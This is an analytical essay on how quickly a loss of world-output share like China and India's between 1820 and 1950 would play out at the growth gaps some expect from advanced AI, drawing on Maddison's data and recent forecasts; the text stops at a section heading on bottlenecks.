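# How fast the Great Divergence would run at AI-era growth rates

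## The Great Divergence and the question of speed

The Great Divergence is the period, mainly the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, in which Western Europe and its offshoots (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) pulled far ahead of Asia in output and income. China and India together accounted for about half of world output in 1820 and less than a tenth in 1950. Both economies were larger in 1950 than in 1820, but the rest of the world had grown faster, by an average of a little under two percentage points a year over those 130 years.

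Artificial intelligence has revived discussion of the episode. Some economists and AI researchers think that advanced AI could let one economy outgrow another by 20 to 100 percentage points a year. A difference that wide would produce the same loss in a small fraction of the time. That fraction is simple to calculate, but it is much harder to say whether real economies would match the calculation and what would happen to the countries that fell behind.

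Most scholarship on the Great Divergence concerns its causes. Frankema (2024), in *From the Great Divergence to South–South Divergence*, calls this debate the field-defining conversation in economic history of the past 25 years. Its key question is why the Industrial Revolution began in Western Europe, specifically Britain, and not in China, India or Japan. One can measure how fast the economies drew apart without answering that question.

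### Shares of world output, 1820 to 1950

Historians measure the divergence in two ways. One is income per head. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, estimate that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as rich in 1950. The other is an economy's share of world output, which depends on both its population and its output per person.

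The standard figures for shares of world output come from the British economist Angus Maddison, who assembled estimates for the whole world back to the year 1. Output here means gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, measured in a common unit that adjusts for price differences between countries. The table gives the shares from Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003).

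| Share of world output (%) | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| India | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| China and India together | 48.9 | 29.2 | 16.3 | 8.7 |
| Western Europe | 23.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| of which United Kingdom | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| United States | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 27.3 |

(A slightly later estimate, from Maddison's *Shares of the Rich and the Rest in the World Economy*, puts China at 4.6% in 1950.)

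The fall was uneven. China lost nearly half of its share in the first fifty years, when its output shrank by about a sixth. Its output then recovered, but its share kept falling because other economies grew faster. Different economies gained at different times. Western Europe made the largest gain before 1870, held level until 1913 and then lost ground, while the United States went from under 2% of world output to more than all of Western Europe. Much of the American rise came from population growth. The US population grew about fifteenfold between 1820 and 1950, and output per person grew between seven and eight times.

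The early figures are rough. Maddison calculates China's output for 1820 by multiplying a population of 381 million by an income of $600 a head, the same income he gives for 1300, 1400 and 1500. The historians Paul Bairoch and Kenneth Pomeranz put Chinese incomes around the end of the eighteenth century close to Western Europe's, while Maddison puts them at half. If Chinese incomes had equalled Western Europe's in 1820, China would have held about half of world output, and the rest of the world would have had to outgrow China and India by a few tenths of a percentage point more each year to reach the shares of 1950. That would make the divergence somewhat faster but not fundamentally different. The last drop in India's share, from 7.5% to 4.2%, is partly due to Maddison counting Pakistan and Bangladesh with the other Asian countries from 1950, instead of with India.

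The dates are also a matter of convention. The economist Deepak Nayyar, in *When Asia Was Economic Superpower* (2013), writes of "a short span of 130 years, from 1820 to 1950", which are years for which Maddison has entries. The previous entry is for 1700, when China's share was 22.3% and had yet to reach its peak, so the decline could have begun before or after 1820. People who speak of "roughly 150 years" mean the same episode with less precise dates, counted either from about 1800 or through to 1973, when China still had 4.6% and India had slipped to 3.1%. Choosing between 130 and 150 years changes a calculation by about 15%, which is very little compared with growth differences ten or more times as large as the historical one.

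### How an economy loses share while it grows

In a hypothetical world of two economies, each initially produces 100 units a year. The faster-growing one, the leader, grows at 3% a year, and the other, the follower, grows at 1%. The growth gap is the leader's rate minus the follower's, here two percentage points a year.

Each year's growth adds to the base for the next, so an economy growing at a steady rate takes as long to go from 100 to 200 units of output as from 200 to 400. This doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate. At 1% growth, the follower doubles its output in 69 years (0.69 divided by 0.01), while the leader, at 3%, takes 23. If both start at 100 units, after 69 years the follower produces 200 and the leader, having doubled three times, produces 800. The follower's share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to 20%, even though its own output has doubled.

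The follower's share falls because of the gap between the two growth rates, whatever their level. Had the leader grown at 11% and the follower at 9%, the follower would also have ended with 20% of world output after 69 years, even though its own output would have grown about 500-fold.

The formula for doubling time assumes continuous compounding, in which growth is added to the base at every moment instead of once at the end of the year. The distinction hardly matters at historical rates, since 3% compounded continuously comes to 3.05% over a year, but it does matter at the rates some people expect from AI. At a rate of 100%, output doubles in a year with annual compounding and multiplies by 2.7 with continuous compounding.

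India's record between 1820 and 1913 looks much like the follower's in the example. In Maddison's figures, its output rose by 83% while world output nearly quadrupled, so its share of world output fell from 16.0% to 7.5%. Even Britain, where industrialisation began, went through a milder version of this. Its output more than tripled between 1870 and 1950, but its share fell from 9.0% to 6.5%. A falling share therefore does not show that a country grew poorer, and whether people in Asia did is a separate question.

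### The comparison with AI

Two official bodies have recently put the Great Divergence in the titles of reports about AI. One is the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, which asks in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) whether the world should expect a second Great Divergence if AI proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution.

The Council compares measures of AI investment, performance and use, but does not forecast any economy's share. It finds the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. American companies and investors put $109 billion of private money into AI in 2024, against $9 billion in China. The United States also had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, though the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the total. Some of the Council's evidence suggests a smaller American lead.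 It cites a Microsoft estimate that the best models from seven countries were within 11 months of one another, and the United States supplied only 19% of the traffic to ChatGPT.

The Council lists studies of how much AI might add to the level of GDP. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects it to make the US economy 0.9 to 1.6% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Goldman Sachs expects 7% for the world over the same period. The highest estimate, 20 to 45% for the United States, comes from a Bank for International Settlements paper by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues. Spread over the decade, Goldman Sachs's figure adds about 0.7 points to annual growth, and even 45% adds less than four. If the United States gained the full 45% and its rivals gained nothing, the gap in annual growth would be about twice the historical one, still far short of 20 points.

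The same list includes a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that the economy would grow by 45% a year if machines could do every human task. Ten years of that growth would multiply output by 41, compared with 1.45 in Aldasoro and colleagues' highest estimate. The Council sets Hanson's case aside because AI that can do everything people do is "generally outside the scope" of its analysis, which deals with "narrow" or "specialized" systems. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter in that year's Economic Report of the President, repeats both the comparison with the Great Divergence and the limit on scope, so the US government's analysis of a second Great Divergence has so far left out the kind of AI that would make it fast.

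The Council also mentions that the European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. China's share fell by about the same proportion over a similar period, from 1820 to 1870. Much of the European decline came from poorer countries catching up, which is a reason not to call it a Great Divergence. Still, it shows that a large economy can lose about half its share within a working lifetime at ordinary rates of growth.

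The other body is the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), whose Asia and Pacific office worries about the poorer countries. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) describes a world that had "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800 and was very unequal by 1900. (Maddison's estimates conflict with this starting point, since they put Western Europe at twice the Asian average by 1820.) UNDP expects AI to widen differences between countries through what it calls a capability gap and a vulnerability gap. Countries need reliable electricity, broadband, skills and computing power to make good use of AI, but about a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are still offline and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. Countries that lack these resources are also the least able to absorb the damage from AI, such as the loss of clerical and entry-level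 jobs.

In *The Next Great Divergence*, Schellekens (2025), the office's chief economist, accepts that AI may help some poor countries leap ahead but thinks the forces widening the gap between countries are likely to dominate. UNDP argues that governments could prevent this divergence by investing in skills, sharing computing power and data across a region, and fitting their plans to what each country can already do.

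According to UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), AI could raise annual growth in Asia and the Pacific by a modest amount, around two percentage points. This figure covers the whole region, including both China, which has nearly 70% of the world's AI patents, and Afghanistan, so it doesn't measure the gap in growth between countries. But if the best-prepared countries gained the full two points and the others gained nothing, the extra gap would be about as wide as the one between Asia and its competitors after 1820, and the divergence would take about as long as it did then.

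Both bodies warn of some countries pulling away from the rest, as in the Great Divergence, but neither changes its pace much or bases its warning on growth of tens of percent a year. The larger figures come from people who examine the case the Council set aside.

If the growth gap were tens of percentage points and stayed constant, the shares would pass through the same values in the same order, only much faster. But the United States added people through births and migration over four or five generations. No country can multiply its population fifteenfold in a few years, so a leader growing that fast would need another source of growth. Japan, which Maddison describes as the only Asian country with an early strategy for catching up, held 3.0% of world output in 1820 and 2.3% in 1870. It took until 1950, eighty years later, to return to 3.0%. If growth sped up many times over but learning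 from the leader did not, a country in Japan's position might lose most of its share before it began to catch up, so the outcome could change as well as the speed.

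## Converting a 130-year share loss into years or months

An economy that grows more slowly than its rival loses share at an uneven rate, even when the gap between their growth rates is constant. The follower in the earlier example, growing at 1% a year against the leader's 3%, drops from 50% of their combined output to 20% in the first 69 years, to 6% in the next 69 and to 1.5% in the 69 after that. It loses 30 percentage points of share in the first period, 14 in the second and about four in the third.

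The follower's output divided by the leader's shrinks by the same factor each time, from 1 to a quarter, a sixteenth and a sixty-fourth, whereas its share of the total does not. An economy's output divided by everyone else's is called its odds, which equal its share divided by one minus its share. A share of 20% gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

### Deriving the formula

Under continuous compounding, an economy that starts with output F and grows at rate f produces F × e^(f × t) after t years, where e is the constant 2.718. If everyone else starts with output L and grows at rate l, they produce L × e^(l × t). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the follower's odds:

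odds after t years = (F / L) × e^(−(l − f) × t)

The two growth rates enter only through l − f, which is the growth gap. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the multiplication into a subtraction:

log-odds after t years = starting log-odds − gap × t

Under a constant gap the log-odds therefore fall in a straight line, and the gap is the slope of the line. Rearranging gives the time that any loss of share takes:

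time = (starting log-odds − final log-odds) / gap

The gap goes into the formula as a fraction, so two points a year is 0.02. In the example, the follower's odds fall from 1, whose logarithm is 0, to 0.25, whose logarithm is −1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.02 gives 69 years, as before.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to follow new variants of a virus. Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues (2022) explain in *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* that if the old strains and the new variant each grow exponentially, the log-odds of the variant's frequency rise in a straight line whose slope is the difference between the growth rates. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang*, a paper on tools for tracking the virus that causes COVID-19, gives the example of a variant with an advantage of 0.1 a day over a single competitor. It goes from 10% to 90% of the total in 44 days,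 because its log-odds have to rise by 4.4. An economy that outgrew everyone else by 100 percentage points a year would go from 10% to 90% of total output in 4.4 years.

Working in odds also lets us apply a historical change to an economy of a different size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay on AI and economic dominance, starts from an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output during the Industrial Revolution and considers a similar rise for the United States, which has about 25%. The American odds are 1 to 3, and multiplying them by eight gives 8 to 3, a share of 73%, close to Forethought's "about 70%". Multiplying the share itself by eight would give 200%, which is impossible.

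The eightfold figure looks high, however. *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (Sanyal, Arora and Sharma, 2026) reprints an early set of Maddison's estimates in which Britain's share rises from 1.1% in 1500 to 2.9% in 1700 and 9.1% in 1870. In these estimates, an eightfold rise takes 370 years, most of them before the Industrial Revolution. Britain's share roughly triples after 1700, and tripling the American odds would take the United States to about half of world output.

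### The growth gap from 1820 to 1950

China and India together held 48.9% of world output in 1820, or odds of 0.96. By 1950 they held 8.7%, or odds of 0.095, a tenfold fall. The natural logarithm of ten is 2.3, and dividing that by 130 years gives a growth gap of just under 1.8 percentage points a year.

The growth rates lead to the same figure. Over 130 years, the combined output of China and India rose by a little over a third, or about 0.24% a year, while output in the rest of the world rose nearly fourteenfold, or about 2.0% a year.

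A constant gap fits the 130 years well, even though they included the Taiping Rebellion, the colonisation of much of Asia and two world wars. The shares for 1870 and 1913 imply a gap of 1.7 points from 1820 to 1870, 1.7 again from 1870 to 1913, and 1.9 from 1913 to 1950, when the change in India's borders exaggerates the loss. If the gap had been at its average every year, China and India would have had 28% of world output in 1870 and 16% in 1913, close to the estimates of 29.2% and 16.3%.

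This steadiness is hard to see in the shares because the same gap in growth rates takes fewer percentage points from a small share than from a large one. China and India lost about 0.4 percentage points of world output a year before 1870 and only 0.2 a year after 1913 because their share was smaller by then, not because the divergence had slowed.

The economies that gained share grew at very different rates, which are averaged together in the overall gap. The United States outgrew China and India by about 3.4 percentage points a year, nearly twice the average gap. But its economy started so small that its growth had little effect on the Asian share for decades.

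### The same loss at larger gaps

The time for the whole loss at a new gap is 2.3 divided by that gap. The table also gives times for two smaller losses.

| Growth gap (points a year) | From 49% to 9%, as in 1820–1950 | From 50% to 25% | From 50% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (historical) | 130 years | 62 years | 23 years |
| 5 | 46 years | 22 years | 8 years |
| 20 | 11.5 years | 5.5 years | 2 years |
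| 30 | 7.7 years | 3.7 years | 16 months |
| 50 | 4.6 years | 2.2 years | 10 months |
| 100 | 2.3 years | 13 months | 5 months |

The row for 30 points matches a common threshold for explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the output of all countries together. Growth at that rate need not change any country's share, since every country could grow at the same rate. The row applies if a leader grows at 30% while everyone else doesn't grow, or at 40% while everyone else grows at 10%.

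The new time depends only on the fall in log-odds and the new gap, so the historical figure of 130 years doesn't affect these results. It is needed only to calculate the old gap. Counting 150 years instead of 130 lowers the old gap from 1.8 points to 1.5, but a new gap of 50 points still gives 4.6 years, provided the shares at each end are the same. The choice of dates changes the answer only if the old gap comes from one dating and the duration from the other.

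The starting share matters more than the dates. If Chinese incomes in 1820 were equal to Western Europe's, China and India began with about 62% of world output, and their log-odds fell by 2.8 instead of 2.3. At a growth gap of 50 points, the loss would then take 5.6 years. This uncertainty is small compared with the difference between adjacent rows of the table.

A larger correction is needed when only one economy speeds up. The table assumes that all economies except the follower grow at the same rate, but people who expect very wide gaps from AI often have a single leading country in mind. Suppose the follower has 49% of world output, the leader 25% and a group of bystanders the remaining 26%, and the leader outgrows both of the others by 50 points a year. The follower then takes 5.9 years to fall to 8.7%, instead of 4.6. If the leader starts with only 15%, about the American share adjusted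 for price differences between countries, the follower takes 6.9 years. The decline takes longer because, as with the United States after 1820, a small economy has to grow for some time before its growth has much effect on the world total. The follower's output relative to the leader's falls at a constant percentage rate from the start, but its share of world output falls slowly at first and then faster.

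### When the loss takes months

At every growth gap in the table, the full Great Divergence takes at least two years. To fit the loss into one year, everyone else's output would have to rise more than tenfold relative to that of China and India, which is a gap of 230 points. If China and India did not grow at all, everyone else would have to double their output about every three and a half months. A loss within six months would need a gap of 460 points, which would change relative output a hundredfold in a year.

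Forethought considers growth this fast in a thought experiment about a company that owns $1 trillion of physical capital (such as machines, factories and buildings), while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. The company has nine months before competitors catch up with its AI. To overtake the rest of the world, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. The experiment concerns capital, not output, and holds the rest of the world's capital fixed, but the same formula applies. Doubling every month under these assumptions gives a growth gap of about 830 points a year. At that rate, the share loss that took China and India 130 years would take a little over three months.

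Forethought would bet against capital doubling monthly immediately after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the work people do), and estimates a doubling time of about a year at that stage. It considers much faster doubling more plausible once AI has also gone through a period of rapidly improving its own software. If the economy doubled every year while the rest of the world stayed static, the growth gap would be 69 percentage points and the historical share loss would take 3.3 years. For the loss to take only months, the gap would have to be far larger than the 20 to 100 points usually discussed. This arithmetic doesn't establish whether an economy could double even once a year.

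An economy with half of world output would fall to 40% in about five months at a growth gap of 100 points, and in about ten months at 50 points. Losing ten points of world output would be a major change in any country's position, and China and India together took about 25 years to lose that much after 1820.

Large economies lose share fastest in absolute terms. The formula implies that an economy's annual rate of loss, in points, is the gap multiplied by its share and by one minus its share. At a gap of 100 points, an economy with 50% of world output loses share at a rate of 25 points a year. The rate is nine points a year for an economy with 10%, and about one point for an economy with 1%. For small economies, the time it takes their share to halve is a more useful measure. Britain had 2.2% of world output in 2025, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) data that Sanyal and colleagues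 use. If everyone else outgrew it by 50 points a year, its share would fall to 1.1% in 17 months.

The decline also has no end point, and each further tenfold fall in the odds takes as long as the last. Had the historical gap continued after 1950, China and India would have fallen from 8.7% of world output to about 1% by 2080. At a gap of 100 points, the same fall would take another 2.3 years.

### Annual rates and doublings

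The gaps in the table are differences between continuously compounded rates, whereas most published growth figures are annual rates. The gap for the Great Divergence is about 1.8 points on either measure, but at the growth rates people discuss for AI, treating annual rates as continuous ones can make the answer wrong by a factor of two.

If a leader grows at 20% a year and a follower does not grow, the leader's output rises by a factor of 1.2 a year relative to the follower's. The natural logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182, so the log-odds of the follower's share take 12.6 years to fall by 2.3. If the leader grows at 100% and the follower at 80%, the difference is still 20 percentage points, but the leader's relative output rises by a factor of only 2 / 1.8, or 1.11, each year. The same fall then takes about 22 years. If the growth rates were continuously compounded, it would take 11.5 years in both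 cases.

Converting each annual rate to a continuous rate before subtracting corrects this error. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of one plus the annual rate, so 100% a year becomes 69% and 80% becomes 59%, a gap of about ten points instead of 20. The conversion also changes the results when the follower doesn't grow. A leader growing at 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, needs 8.8 years instead of the table's 7.7, and one growing at 100% a year needs 3.3 years instead of 2.3.

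Another error is to count only the leader's doublings, because the share loss depends on the gap between the leader's and the follower's growth rates. Between 1820 and 1950, output outside China and India doubled just under four times. If AI let the leading economy double its output every year, four years would be enough to repeat the Great Divergence only if the follower were nearly stagnant, as China and India were. If the follower doubled its output every two years, the gap in growth rates would be half the leader's rate, and the loss would take 6.6 years, or more than six doublings of the leader's output.

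The leader needs 3.3 doublings multiplied by its growth rate and divided by the gap between its growth rate and the follower's. A leader growing at a continuous 20% against a static follower needs 3.3 doublings, a tenfold rise in output, which takes 11.5 years. A leader growing at 100% against a follower growing at 80% also takes 11.5 years but needs nearly 17 doublings. Its output rises about 100,000-fold and the follower's about 10,000-fold. The final shares are the same in both cases.

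### China after 1978

China's recovery after its 1978 economic reforms provides a check on the formula at a wider growth gap. The table shows China's share in the IMF data and the average number of percentage points a year by which China must have outgrown the rest of the world.

| Period | China's share at start and end (%) | Implied gap (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2000 | 4.0 to 6.7 | 6.8 |
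| 2000–2010 | 6.7 to 12.7 | 7.1 |
| 2010–2020 | 12.7 to 18.5 | 4.5 |
| 2020–2025 | 18.5 to 19.6 | 1.4 |

Projecting the 1992–2000 gap forward gives China a share of 12.4% in 2010, close to the actual 12.7%. For 2025 the projection overshoots, giving 28% against an actual 19.6%, because China's lead in growth narrowed sharply after 2010. The gap also depends on the source of the figures. In the Brookings Institution's *Chinese Economic Performance in the Long Run* (2008), the transcript of a talk, Maddison puts China's growth from 1978 to 2003 at 7.9% a year, against an official 9.6%. Over 25 years, that difference changes China's odds by a factor of about 1.5. China Daily's *China's GDP accounts for 6% of the world* (2008) reports official shares, unadjusted for price differences, of 1.8% in 1978 and 6% in 2007, which imply an average gap of 4.3 points. Even the highest figure in the table,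 7.1 points, is only about a third of the 20 points at the low end of what some people expect from AI.

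## Where growth gaps of 20 to 100 points could come from

Poorer countries are currently outgrowing richer ones. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year over the past two decades, while emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, according to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a mid-2026 survey. This gap of a little over two points is wider than the one that reduced China and India's share of world output after 1820. If it lasted, the advanced economies would lose as much ground in about a century. For a rich country to outgrow the emerging economies by 20 points, its growth would have to rise more than tenfold while theirs stayed the same.

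Researchers have worked out in some detail how fast an economy automated by AI could grow, but the gaps between economies mostly have to be derived from those growth rates. A wide gap also requires a reason why some economies would grow that fast and others wouldn't.

### Workers that factories can make

A company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone does not double its output, because it has no one to run the new machines. Similarly, an economy can build factories quickly, but its workforce grows only through births and migration. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses this limit to explain why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment rather than adding more. If AI and robots could do all the work, factories could produce their own workers. Doubling the machines would then double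 output, the extra output could go into more machines, and the economy could grow as fast as the machines could copy themselves.

The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, express this as a formula. They divide human work into small tasks of differing complexity and assume that machines take over more complex tasks as computing power grows. Machines can do everything after 20 years in one scenario and after five in another. From then on, output is almost proportional to the stock of capital, and the economy settles into steady growth:

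growth rate = (A − ρ − δ) / η

Korinek and Suh set A, the output that each unit of capital produces in a year, at 0.5. δ, the share of capital that wears out each year, is 0.1. ρ, the rate at which people discount the future, is 0.04, and η, their reluctance to give up consumption now for more later, is 2. The growth rate is therefore (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2, or 18% a year, which doubles output in just under four years. When automation continues at its usual pace, the same model gives about 2%.

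The parameters also imply that people reinvest 56% of output. Since each unit of capital produces half a unit of output, this adds 28% to the capital stock each year. But 10% of the stock wears out, which leaves growth of 18%.

Korinek and Suh chose these values to illustrate the model, and other reasonable values give quite different results. If η were 1 instead of 2, people would reinvest 92% of output and the economy would grow by 36% a year. If each unit of capital produced twice as much, growth would be 43%. (In an extension of the model, a fixed supply of land or minerals eventually brings growth to a stop.)

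### Growth rates from industrial data

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, tries to measure what Korinek and Suh assume. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers the electricity, ore and machining that smelters need. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

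Binder takes the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaces human labour with robots and computer chips. He then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested all their output. He finds that output could double roughly every year with American production methods from 2017 and no new technology. Tables for other advanced economies give similar results. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories lengthens the doubling time, but it remains well under two years.

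The cost of robots has little effect on the growth rate. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, and even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the growth rate. The limit on growth is the time that factories, power plants and machine tools need to produce their own replacements and additions.

Production could also change to suit robots. Companies would no longer need offices, and they could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine designed to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. Some older methods might return, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used many workers and relatively little machinery. That would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap and machinery scarce. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the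 doubling time falls to between four and eight months, though he considers several of them uncertain.

These are upper limits for an economy that makes machinery, materials and energy but very few consumer goods. Today's economy has a different mix of industries and would take several years to shift to that one. The calculation also assumes AI that can do any human job, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. Leontief's success in forecasting steel supports using the tables, but his forecast was for an economy that still ran on human labour.

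Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar speed by rougher methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They first compare US manufacturers' output with their physical capital. In 2022, the value manufacturers added was about half the value of that capital, so they would need about two years to reproduce it. Factories that ran day and night under better management would need a year or less.

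Davidson and Hadshar's second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new robots would also need new factories, and building those in a hurry is expensive. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would take over the human planning and design work in making robots. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

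The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, since Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method. Davidson and Hadshar also give different doubling times, on the order of a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. If robots and everything else doubled every three years, the economy would grow at 23% a year, just under 20 points faster than one growing at 4.4%.

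Forethought also describes a stage before robots take over, in which AI directs human workers through cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would become twice as productive, that better organisation would triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, which they round to a tenfold gain. If every economy except the follower made that gain, it would repeat the entire Great Divergence without any robots. But the estimate is very rough. The tripling assumes that AI could bring average firms up to the level of the best ones, whose advantages may include locations and customers that other firms can't copy. A tenfold rise in output would also need far more materials and energy.

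In the last stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, very small machines build things at the scale of atoms. Growth would speed up along the way as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar suggest an eventual doubling time of days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose populations take about six weeks.

### Physical output and GDP

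Binder's figures are for physical output, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of machines, and he does not convert them into GDP. GDP weights goods by their prices, which full automation would change enormously.

Suppose machine-made goods double every year while the amount of human service, such as babysitting and live singing, stays the same. If people spend half their money on each, GDP grows at a continuously compounded rate of 35% a year, half the 69% rate for goods. As goods become cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on them even while buying more. If that share falls to a tenth, GDP grows at only 7% a year, even though factories still double their output every year.

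Binder accepts that human services would become expensive relative to manufactured goods. He prefers to measure physical output because military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much an economy builds, whatever the price. Maddison's shares, used here to measure the Great Divergence, are shares of GDP. An economy that failed to automate could lose most of its share of the world's steel and weapons production within a few years while its share of GDP fell much more slowly. Binder's growth rates therefore give gaps in physical output, and the corresponding gaps in GDP could be much smaller.

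### From growth rates to gaps

One economy might outgrow another because it has automated and the other hasn't. If both have automated, one might reinvest more or use better production methods. The table gives one or two examples of each, with the growth gap and how long the historical share loss would take at that gap. Growth rates are continuously compounded, so doubling every year counts as 69%, and an annual rate of 4.4% counts as 4.3%.

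| Leader | Follower | Gap (points a year) | Time for the 1820–1950 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh's automated economy (18%) | Not automated, growing at today's 4.4% | 14 | 17 years |
| Doubles every 12 months | Not automated, growing at today's 4.4% | 65 | 3.5 years |
| Doubles every 12 months | Automated, doubles every 20 months | 28 | 8 years |
| Doubles every 8 months | Automated, doubles every 12 months | 35 | 7 years |
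| Doubles every 4 months | Automated, doubles every 8 months | 104 | 2.2 years |

The times apply if everyone except the follower grows at the leader's rate. With a single leader that starts at 25% of world output, the 3.5 years in the second row would become 4.6.

Korinek and Suh's growth rate produces a gap of less than 20 points, even against an economy with no automation. A gap of 100 points is possible only at Binder's fastest estimate, with the follower growing at no more than about half the leader's rate. Most of the range from 20 to 100 points therefore depends on doubling times of about a year or less.

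The 28-point gap comes entirely from different reinvestment rates. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output and consumed the rest would double every 20 months, compared with about 12 months for one that reinvested everything. Consumption in the slower economy would also double every 20 months, but that economy's share of output would fall from 49% to 9% in about eight years.

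The gap could be wider than that, because "roughly every year" is rounded. If growth is proportional to the share of output reinvested, an economy that doubles every 20 months while reinvesting half its output would double every ten months if it reinvested everything. The gap would then be 42 points, and the loss would take five and a half years.

However, there is an argument that automation by itself need not change anyone's share of capital. Someone who owns 1% of the world's machines, earns the same return as every other owner and reinvests the same proportion will still own 1% after any number of doublings. Korinek and Suh's formula has no term for size, so it gives a large economy the same growth rate as a small one with the same parameters. On this view, explosive growth would preserve the distribution of capital that existed when the growth began.

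The argument holds only if the follower owns capital and can earn the same returns. Labour receives about 60% of income in the United States today, and a country that lives mainly on wages would have less to reinvest than its share of world output suggests. If investors in the follower country bought shares in the leader's robot factories, they could keep their share of world income even as their own country's share of world GDP collapsed, because GDP counts output where it is produced.

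Competition may also keep reinvestment rates from diverging far. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output, since those that didn't would fall behind. This supports his high growth rates but makes a lasting gap less likely. With a maximum growth rate of 69%, if the leader reinvested everything and the follower 90%, the gap would be only seven points, and the historical loss would take 33 years to repeat. A gap of 20 points would require reinvestment rates 29 percentage points apart, such as 80% and 51%. An economy might choose to consume that much more than its rival, but it could see the consequences within a few years.

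### Forecasts of modest growth

Most economists expect nothing close to these growth rates. Acemoglu's ten-year range for the United States is among the lowest estimates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts the midpoint of his range to about 0.12 percentage points of growth a year. If one side gained that much and the other gained nothing, the Great Divergence would take nearly 1,900 years.

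Binder objects that an estimate this low essentially freezes AI at its 2023 capabilities for a decade. Assumptions about capability make a large difference in such calculations. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9%) by the average productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%). The productivity gain is extrapolated from experiments with successive AI models, assuming that models keep improving. The result is a gain of about 20% over ten years, or 1.8 points a year. This is many times Acemoglu's figure, but if only the leader benefited, the growth gap would only match the historical one.

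*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection more directly by asking experts what would happen if AI improved very quickly. In its "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The 69 economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name. Their median forecast for US growth in 2050 under this scenario was 3.5% a year, only one percentage point above their unconditional forecast. AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

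For the rapid scenario, the economists gave an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7%. Even if a leader grew at 7% and a follower at 1%, the historical loss would take 40 years. Economists explained their forecasts by citing work that would still need people, ageing populations, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. They also noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and some pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

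The institute's later survey, from June and July 2026, is the closest to a forecast of a gap. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects growth in 2050 to be 5% in advanced economies and about 6% in emerging ones. Rich countries would benefit more from AI, but poorer countries would still be gaining share of world output. Experts put a 10% chance on growth of at least 10% in advanced economies, and the same chance on at least 11% in emerging ones. The survey asked about the two groups separately, so these answers don't show how likely one group is to boom without the other.

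The rapid scenario is also less extreme than the case Binder analyses. Respondents had to imagine machines that are better than people at most tasks, while Binder assumes machines have taken over all tasks. If a few tasks still need people, they may limit growth in the rest of the economy.

### Bottlenecks

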